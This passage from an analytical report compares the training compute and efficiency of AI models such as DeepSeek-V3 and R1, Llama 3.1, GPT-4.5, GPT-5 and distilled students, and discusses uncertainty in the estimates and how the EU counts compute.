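The technical report states that this cost figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, took the figure at face value but objected to comparing it with the billions that American companies spend in total. He cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth around $1 billion.

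A dollar figure also depends on the price of an hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* came within about 10% of DeepSeek's chip-hours but predicted a cost of only $2.9 million, because it assumed cheaper computation. Meta published no cost for Llama 3.1 405B, but Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*, compared the chip time, which was 30.84 million hours for Meta's model. The table adds the FLOP counts and two assumed prices:

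| Unit | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP by the rule of thumb | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.5 |
| FLOP including attention | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10.3 |
| Chip-hours | 2.79 million | 30.84 million | 11.1 |
| Cost if both chips rent for $2 an hour | $5.6 million | $62 million | 11.1 |
| Cost if Meta's H100s rent for $3 | $5.6 million | $93 million | 16.6 |

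The FLOP and chip-hour ratios are close only because both runs averaged about 35% of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek needed 8-bit arithmetic to reach that rate. If the 8-bit arithmetic made the run 1.5 times as fast, the same training in 16 bits would have taken 4.2 million chip-hours. The chip-hour ratio would then be about 7, while the FLOP ratio would still be 11.5.

### Llama 3.1 405B as the rival

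The ratio of 11.5 would be the compute-efficiency factor if the two models performed equally well, but they did not. DeepSeek tested both base models itself. On MMLU-Pro, V3 scored 64.4% and Llama scored 52.8%. On The Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, Llama predicted the text slightly better, with a loss of 0.542 bits per byte against V3's 0.548.

The formula for models with unequal compute turns these scores into compute-efficiency factors. The slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated for MMLU-Pro makes V3's lead on the exam equivalent to another 4.6-fold increase in compute, which gives a factor of about 53. V3 trails on The Pile, and would need about 1.9 times as much compute to catch up if the curve from Gundlach and colleagues is a fair guide. That lowers the factor to about 6. Both slopes are rough, but they would have to be very wrong to account for the ninefold difference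 between the two factors. The training data is a likelier reason, because DeepSeek increased the share of mathematics and programming in it, which probably helps more with exam questions than with predicting ordinary text.

Even the lower factor is weak evidence about American labs in general. Meta trained its model on 15.6 trillion tokens and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion, so nearly all of the difference in compute comes from Meta's model using 405 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion. Meta chose a dense design because it was simpler and more stable to train. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the approach as applying straightforward methods at increasing scale, with few changes to the architecture of Llama 2. The comparison therefore mainly measures how much compute a well-built mixture of experts saves over a dense model, and other labs were already using mixtures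 of experts.

The compute ratio is much smaller when V3 is compared with a different Llama model. Epoch AI compared it with Llama 3 70B, which used about twice as much compute as V3 and scored clearly lower. Someone who quotes only the compute could call DeepSeek about twice or more than ten times as efficient as Meta, depending on which Llama model they choose.

### A small model that looks wasteful

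Llama 3.1 8B used less than a quarter of V3's compute, but that was a lot for a model of its ability. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the figure listed in *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. For nearly the same compute, one method in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), recommends about 67 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the paper recommends 220 to 410 billion tokens, depending on the method, so Meta trained a smaller model on at least 35 times as many tokens.

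The paper's formula for loss, which Ho and colleagues later adapted, can be used to estimate how much extra compute this took. With the paper's constants, a 26-billion-parameter model trained on 2.3 trillion tokens would reach the same loss as the 8-billion-parameter model using 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, half the compute. With constants that Epoch AI researchers later fitted to the same experiments, a 34-billion-parameter model would need only 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth. By this calculation, the small Llama looks two to five times less efficient than a compute-optimal model trained with the same methods and data.

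Meta got a model that takes less compute to run. Answering takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the 26-billion-parameter model would need more than three times as much compute to serve. With either set of constants, the savings offset the extra training compute after the model has processed around 10 trillion tokens for users, which a popular model can easily exceed.

Alibaba went further with Qwen3-8B, which it trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training this small model took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about half as much compute as V3. V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, compared with 39 for Llama 3.1 405B and nearly 1,900 for Llama 3.1 8B. A fair comparison of training recipes would have to correct for these differences, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is less well established for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones.

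### R1 against o1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model made by applying more reinforcement learning to V3. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which scored higher on 6 of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported scores for both models.

Epoch AI estimated the compute for the main reinforcement-learning phase from the number of answers the model had to write. It assumed 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question, taking the numbers of questions and answers from an earlier DeepSeek paper. At an assumed average of 4,000 tokens per answer, the model wrote about 2 trillion tokens. Writing and learning from each token takes 8 FLOP per active parameter, so the phase used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI put the cost of all the training between V3 and R1 at around $1 million, and warned that the true total could easily be half as large.

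Epoch AI's estimate was too high. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000. At $2 an hour, that is 147,000 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips worked as efficiently as they had in pretraining. Using DeepSeek's figure only lowers R1's total from about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP to 3.5 × 10^24, because V3's pretraining accounts for most of it.

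The evidence for o1's training compute is much weaker. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP with 4 × 10^25 for o1, and calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the compute or the number of parameters. A commenter on *Simple reasons for DeepSeek V3 and R1 efficiencies* guessed that GPT-4o used four times as much compute as the original GPT-4, or about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. That would double R1's advantage from 10-fold to 20-fold.

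Prices can't replace the missing compute figures. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1 and DeepSeek charged about $2.20 for R1, a 27-fold difference. Epoch AI thought most of the gap came from OpenAI's profit margin.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei argued that V3 was roughly what anyone should have expected by the end of 2024. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about 4-fold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote in January 2025, so a model of equal quality should by then have been 3 to 4 times cheaper to train. He judged V3 to be behind the leading American models by about a factor of 2 in compute, an estimate he considered generous to DeepSeek. Multiplying the two factors gives an expected saving of up to 8-fold.

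Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $50 million, it cost about 4 to 9 times as much as V3's $5.6 million. He concluded that DeepSeek was at best on the existing trend of falling training costs. He set aside reports that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of Western models.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed trend. With a 2-fold yearly improvement, the low end of Ho's range, the expected saving over the same 9 to 12 months would be 3 to 4 times, and V3 would be on or ahead of the trend. With Ho's best guess of 10-fold, the expected saving would be 11 to 20 times, and V3 would be well behind. Ho's rates are for compute and Amodei's is for cost, so they are only roughly comparable. The quality gap is also Amodei's own judgement of a competitor, in an essay that argued for stricter export controls on chips to China.

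Amodei's argument does rule out the most dramatic claim about V3, that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions. He also said the American models that V3 nearly matched were 7 to 10 months older, so part of the 4- to 9-fold gap reflects progress that other labs were making too. Epoch AI reached a similar view by comparing V3 with American models, and guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in efficiency.

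### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek has continued to publish the two numbers that the rule of thumb requires. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 400 |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2,460 |
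| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 670 |

The figure for V4-Pro is somewhat higher than the 8 × 10^24 FLOP implied by Magic's claim to have matched the model with about 50 times less compute. If Magic's run used exactly half of GPT-3's compute, V4-Pro used about 60 times as much as Magic's run.

DeepSeek also tested the new base models alongside V3.2, an updated version of V3, under identical conditions. V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks, although it used about a third less training compute than Epoch AI's estimate for V3.2-Exp. On MMLU-Pro, V4-Flash scored 68.3% and V3.2 scored 65.5%. The slope from Mertens and colleagues implies that V4-Flash is about 2.2 times as efficient on that exam. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, V4-Flash scored 56.8%, below V3.2's 63.9%. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on six times as many tokens per active parameter as V3, which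 makes it cheap to serve but probably means the comparison understates the improvement in the training recipe.

Outsiders cannot check V4's compute figures as thoroughly as V3's. DeepSeek's account of V4's pretraining gives no chip-hours or dollar cost, so a wrong token count would be harder to notice. The account is also vague about the training data, as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes. During post-training, DeepSeek moved V4's expert parameters to a 4-bit format. Current chips process this format no faster than 8-bit numbers, but future chips could. When DeepSeek compares the compute needed to run V4 and V3.2, it converts operations into "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", because a plain count would treat operations in different formats as equal.

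## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: comparing models whose training compute is not published

OpenAI doesn't publish parameter or token counts for its leading models, so outsiders can't check its training compute the way they checked DeepSeek's. They have to estimate it from indirect evidence. Two published estimates for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, differ by a factor of 62. Depending on which one an analyst uses, OpenAI looks either several times more or several times less efficient than a rival with an equally good model. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 are even harder to compare because their scores also depend on how much compute they use to answer.

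### Counting chips and days

The most direct evidence of training compute is the number of chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Epoch AI based the chip count on a third party's estimate and on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the true values could lie outside them.

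Epoch AI used these figures to estimate cost, but they can also be used to estimate training compute. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the smallest cluster and shortest run give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest cluster and longest run give 5.6 × 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *How to update if pre-training is dead*, assumed 100,000 chips running for three months and got 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 6 × 10^26 if OpenAI used 8-bit numbers. OpenAI has not said which format it used.

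A comparison with GPT-4 gives a similar answer. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow assumes GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. But the GPT-4 figure is also an outside estimate, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it relies on leaked data for the cluster size and training duration.

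### From price to size, and from size to compute

A model's price and speed give clues to its size. Chips read the model's active parameters from memory to generate each token, so a larger model is usually slower and more expensive to run. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*, a page for software developers, lists a price of $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 and $2 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.5 is probably much larger, but the price ratio of 37.5 is a poor guide to how much larger because prices also depend on profit margins and available computing capacity. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI did not have enough capacity to offer GPT-4.5 to most users at first, which gave it a good reason to set a high price. Outside experts guessed that the model had as many as 4 or 5 trillion parameters.

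Getting from size to training compute also requires the number of training tokens. Thompson, who runs the website LifeArchitect.AI, starts by multiplying the estimated size by an assumed number of tokens per parameter. Any error in the size then counts twice. If each parameter gets r tokens, then D = r × N, and the rule of thumb becomes

C = 6 × r × N^2

A size estimate that is wrong by a factor of 2 therefore makes the compute estimate wrong by a factor of 4. Errors of that size are likely. Thompson quotes Epoch AI's Ege Erdil, who put OpenAI's o1 at about 200 billion parameters and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of 2. The ratio r of training tokens to active parameters is even less certain. Among models whose developers publish both numbers, it ranges at least from 39 for Llama 3.1 405B to 2,460 for DeepSeek's V4-Flash.

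### Inferring compute from test scores

In a 2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, apparently by working backwards from its test scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fitted a curve relating scores to training compute, using models whose compute it knew. It then used the curves to estimate a closed model's compute from its score on each benchmark, and took the median. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

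A figure obtained this way can't be used to compare efficiency, because the method assumes that the closed model is about as efficient as the models on the curve. If a lab has an unusually good training recipe, the method overestimates how much compute it used. This may be why, in the check, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, whose true training compute was 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI chose not to apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because recipes had improved since the release of the other models it had estimated this way, so the result would probably have been too high.

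### A 62-fold disagreement

In their study of 809 models, Mertens and colleagues used 10^27.6 (4.0 × 10^27) FLOP for GPT-4.5. This is 62 times Epoch AI's figure and almost certainly too high. Even 100,000 H100s running for 165 days would have performed only 1.4 × 10^27 operations at their full 16-bit peak, or 2.8 × 10^27 at their full 8-bit peak.

One possible explanation is that the figure counts all of the model's parameters instead of the active ones, as the study's figure for DeepSeek-V3 appears to do. With 4 or 5 trillion parameters, 10^27.6 FLOP implies 130 to 170 trillion training tokens. If GPT-4.5 is a mixture of experts that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, training it on the same number of tokens would take 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is within the range implied by the cluster. OpenAI has not published the model's design, so this is a guess.

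The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters when GPT-4.5 is compared with xAI's Grok 3, which Epoch AI put at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and labelled a high-precision estimate. It assumes for simplicity that the two models performed equally well:

| Source of the GPT-4.5 estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | More efficient lab |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from test scores | 6.4 × 10^25 | OpenAI, by a factor of 7 |
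| Smallest cluster, shortest run | 1.2 × 10^26 | OpenAI, by a factor of 4 |
| Largest cluster, longest run | 5.6 × 10^26 | xAI, by a factor of 1.2 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 4.0 × 10^27 | xAI, by a factor of 9 |

The two estimates from the cluster are the most believable, and even they disagree about which lab is ahead.

The same disagreement affects the study's conclusion that compute drives progress at the frontier. GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 log-odds higher than Llama 2 70B, and Mertens and colleagues attributed 2.9 log-odds to compute, which is more than the whole improvement. With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, compute would account for 1.5 log-odds, about 60% of the improvement.

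Estimates often disagree, though usually by less than this. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels compute figures "Confident" if they are accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" if within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" if within a factor of 30. Epoch AI's *Changelog* explains that these ranges are 90% confidence intervals. Comparing two models combines the errors in both figures. If the errors are independent, the ratio of two "Confident" figures could be wrong by a factor of about 4.7 in either direction, and the ratio of two "Likely" figures by a factor of about 26. Even with two "Confident" figures, a fivefold difference between labs is therefore barely detectable, and a 30% difference is much too small to detect.

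### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

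Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made extra post-training far more valuable. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and cost far less because post-training was so small. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and still reach the same performance. In its example, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training.

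OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have required more experiments, more training data and more time than OpenAI had, especially since Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. In this account, OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. The account is plausible but depends on rough estimates. Epoch AI says the estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

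If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, GPT-5 is more efficient on tasks where it performs better, such as programming and search. The size of the gain is unknown, because GPT-5 could have used half as much compute or a tenth as much.

Combining figures from different sources could reverse the result. On its page *GPT 5*, LifeArchitect.AI guesses that GPT-5 has 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters and was trained on about 114 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb then gives 2 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP. That is less than the 4.0 × 10^27 that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5, but 3 to 32 times Epoch AI's figure for the same model, 6.4 × 10^25. An analyst who took GPT-5's compute from LifeArchitect.AI and GPT-4.5's from Epoch AI would conclude that GPT-5 used more.

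### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Training compute estimates that leave out post-training may no longer be close to the true total. The omission made almost no difference when post-training took 1% as much compute as pretraining, but Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1%, reasoning training would use as much compute as pretraining after eight months, and a figure that covered only pretraining would be half the true total. Epoch AI did not expect such fast growth to last much more than a year.

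Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for reasoning training. To estimate OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI had to assume that reasoning training for o1 and related models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the base model.

Reasoning models also use more inference compute, which raises their scores without adding to training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimates the combined size of the two effects. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to compare GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o. To match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute as it used. Across benchmarks and models, the equivalent increase in pretraining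 compute ranged from none to 100-fold, with a central estimate of around 10-fold.

To separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking, Epoch AI looked at Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without "extended thinking". Users can also limit the thinking, for example to 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. Epoch AI assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. On a logarithmic scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain over its predecessor was about half as large without extended thinking as with it. If the total gain is 10-fold, reasoning training and longer thinking therefore contribute about 3.2-fold each.

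Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and higher limits on thinking tended to produce larger gains. If the benefit grows linearly with the logarithm of the token count, writing about twice as many tokens helps as much as a 30% advantage in training efficiency. A small difference in how long two labs' models think during a test could therefore hide such an advantage or make one appear where none exists.

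The gain from reasoning also depends on the task. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition, as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. On GeoBench, which tests recognising places in images, reasoning models barely did better than other models. A lab that invests heavily in reasoning will therefore look much more efficient on a mathematics test than on GeoBench.

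Epoch AI calls parts of its method "quite suspicious". It had few models to compare, and it had to guess which base model some reasoning models came from. It also ignored improvements in pretraining, which could make the estimated gain from reasoning too low. The compute figures for the GPT models are uncertain too. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o ranges from 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### What the final training run leaves out

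Developers spend most of their research compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release, rather than on final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, combining $3 billion of reported training costs with an estimated $2 billion for research. The reported figure for research compute was $1 billion, but this was only one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI doubled it by assuming that the cost was spread over two years. Final training runs for released models, including GPT-4.5, accounted for about $500 million of the total.

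Two Chinese companies later provided a comparison. MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those amounts with the estimated cost of the models that each company had released:

| Company | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs | Total divided by final runs |
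|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

The filings gave only total spending, so Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from FLOP. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's total includes computing services bought from other companies but not any hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

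These are also shares of spending. The shares of FLOP are probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when researchers fix bugs and restart failed jobs, than during a final run.

If one lab reported all its research compute and another reported only its final run, the first could look 4 to 10 times less efficient even if both used the same recipe. The comparison would still be skewed if both labs reported all their research compute. With equally good recipes, a lab that spent 9.6% of its compute on final runs would look 2.4 times less efficient than one that spent 22.6%, because it did more research.

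The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 may also depend on whether training compute includes experiments. Reports projected that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final run took less.

A model's training compute is harder to define when other models helped train it. According to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI was using GPT-4.5 internally to help train other models. If GPT-4.5 wrote some of GPT-5's training data, an analyst would have to decide whether to include the compute used to write it in GPT-5's total.

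### How the European Commission counts

The EU's AI Act requires a definition, because developers have extra obligations if they train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission (2025) explained what to count in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For this threshold, developers should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but there are several exceptions:

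| Use of compute | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that the public can't access, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning | No |
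| Evaluations and safety tests | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate 100 to get those 10. An abandoned training run would probably not count if the developer used only its lessons for the next run, because the guidelines exclude compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it.

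These rules can change a model's total considerably. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Of those tokens, 2 trillion are synthetic, selected from 20 trillion generated by an earlier model of the same size. Generating all 20 trillion tokens, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, took another 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which raises the total by 67% to 10^25. If the developer had published the synthetic data, the total would have stayed at 6 × 10^24.

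The guidelines count every operation equally, whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

Developers can use any method that they believe gives a result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, but they must document their assumptions. That margin is reasonable for deciding which models need more oversight, but it is too wide for comparing labs that differ by several tens of percent. Suppose two equally good models have reported training compute of 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The first lab appears 30% more efficient. If each figure could be wrong by 30%, the true ratio of the second lab's compute to the first's could be anything from 0.7 to 2.4, so the second lab might be more efficient. With the same margin, a reported fivefold difference would mean a true difference of 2.7-fold to 9.3-fold. The reported figures would have to differ by a factor of nearly 1.9 before readers could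 tell which lab had used less compute.

### What labs disclose in 2026

Outsiders will not see most of the figures that developers prepare under these rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers must record the computational resources they used and give the records to the EU's AI Office on request. They must publish a summary of the training content, but not the amount of compute. The Commission must protect trade secrets in the information it receives. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine companies that break the rules.

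Companies differ widely in what they disclose. In 2026 DeepSeek gave the active parameters and training tokens for its V4 models, while OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models without their training compute. Epoch AI's 2025 list had high-precision compute figures for 9 of its 33 models, and none of those 9 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Companies sometimes give hints about training compute without publishing a figure. Anthropic told Interconnects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI used Anthropic's comments on cost to estimate that the model took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

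Denain and Wu hope to learn more if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public. Their filings would probably give compute in dollars, as those of MiniMax and Z.ai did. To convert between dollars and FLOP, Denain and Wu assumed that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3 and that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining. Across those ranges, the amount of compute that a given sum buys varies by a factor of 4.7.

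## Distilled models: how training data changes apparent efficiency

A model's published parameter and training token counts can leave out most of the compute behind it. If another model wrote part of the training text, neither count includes the compute used to train that other model. One of the small models that DeepSeek made from R1 is about twice as efficient as DeepSeek-V3 by the usual count, but a third less efficient if R1's training is included. Training data can also raise a score by preparing a model for one kind of test. When researchers gave old and new models the same preparation, more than 90% of the new models' advantage at equal compute disappeared.

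### What the student doesn't have to do

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, called the teacher. R1 is a good example because DeepSeek described the teacher's training and released the students. DeepSeek began with R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, and the training reinforced the attempts that reached the right answer. Over about 5.3 million attempts, its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

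DeepSeek later had a more polished version of the model answer many questions several times each, and kept only the correct answers. With some general examples added, such as writing tasks, this gave 804,745 worked examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek used them to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama family. The smaller models learned to predict the examples token by token, as in pretraining, so they could learn from complete, successful reasoning without having to find it through millions of attempts of their own.

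*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's distilled models did better than a small model trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. A small model might not have discovered on its own what the distilled models learned from a larger model's outputs.

Training the student on the examples accounts for a tiny share of the total compute. For a student with 14 billion parameters, one pass takes 6 × 14 billion parameters × 4.3 billion tokens, or about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Alibaba had already used roughly 4,000 times as much, 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, to pretrain the underlying Qwen2.5 model on about 18 trillion tokens. Even several passes over the examples would barely change the total.

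### MATH and GPQA give different savings

Epoch AI's newsletter compares R1 with its four Qwen2.5 students on AIME, on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
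| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH. On GPQA Diamond, where random guessing gets 25%, it scores 9 points above chance, while R1 scores 46 points above. Ho estimates that distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, and finds it suspicious that the two figures are so far apart.

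The training examples probably explain much of the difference. Three quarters of them were about mathematics or programming, and only 1.3% were about science and related subjects. Worked solutions can teach a student model how to approach a problem, but science questions often depend on facts it must already have learned in pretraining. DeepSeek also built the two smallest students on versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, so Alibaba's data, as well as R1, contributed to their MATH scores.

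### Counting the teacher

R1's training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it for pretraining V3. An analyst could leave this out of a student's total, include all of it, or divide it among several students. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested five of R1's students, so the table uses a fifth as an example of sharing:

| Student | Teacher left out (FLOP) | A fifth of the teacher | All of the teacher |
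|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.6 × 10^23 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.6 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen 14B | 1.5 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Qwen 32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 |

To turn these totals into efficiency factors, we need another model with the same performance. V3 scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond, the same as the 14B student, and used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in training. The student is therefore 2.2 times as efficient as V3 if we count none of the teacher's compute, 1.5 times if we count a fifth of it, and 0.66 times if we count all of it.

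On MATH, the 7B student scored 92.8% and V3 scored 90.2%. The student was at least 4.3, 2.3 and 0.8 times as efficient as V3 under the same three ways of counting.

Some of the apparent saving in training compute comes from using more compute at inference, because the students reason at length before answering and V3 mostly doesn't. V3 was also trained partly with a teacher, since DeepSeek used an early R1 model in its post-training.

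If all of R1's training compute is counted toward a student distilled from it, the student's total will always be higher than V3's, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. But leaving out the teacher's compute can also mislead, by making the 32B student look like a copy of R1 that took little compute to train. Alibaba had used about as much compute to pretrain the student's base model as DeepSeek used for R1, and the student scored lower than R1 on all three tests.

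Dividing R1's training compute among its students is arbitrary because the number of students isn't fixed. DeepSeek released a sixth student, and anyone can download R1 and train more. Each new student would reduce the compute assigned to the others and make them look more efficient, without any change to the models.

Whether to count the teacher's training compute depends on the question. A company that already has access to R1 can leave it out, because it wants to know how much compute one more student would take. That is also the relevant figure for catch-up efficiency. A company starting without a teacher has to count the compute for both models. The European Commission's rules exclude the teacher's training but generally count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. R1 needed about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP to generate 4.3 billion tokens. Even if DeepSeek had discarded nine answers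 for every one it kept, generating the data would add only 0.2% to the 14B student's total.

### How much of a compute gap distillation can close

American developers have used distillation for years. DistilBERT, released in 2019, was a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI notes that it kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. That is a 33-fold reduction if the compute used to train BERT, the teacher model, is left out. If that compute is counted in full, DistilBERT took 103% as much as BERT and performed slightly worse, although it needed less compute to run.

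OpenAI distils its own large models into "mini" versions. Ho infers from the mini models' speed that they may have several times fewer parameters than the originals. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Microsoft's Phi models owed most of their advantage to carefully chosen and synthetic data. The first, released in 2023, had only 1.3 billion parameters and was trained to program partly on textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The usual count of its training compute excludes any compute used for GPT-3.5. The same kind of omission helps explain Microsoft's 60-fold factor in the study of 809 models.

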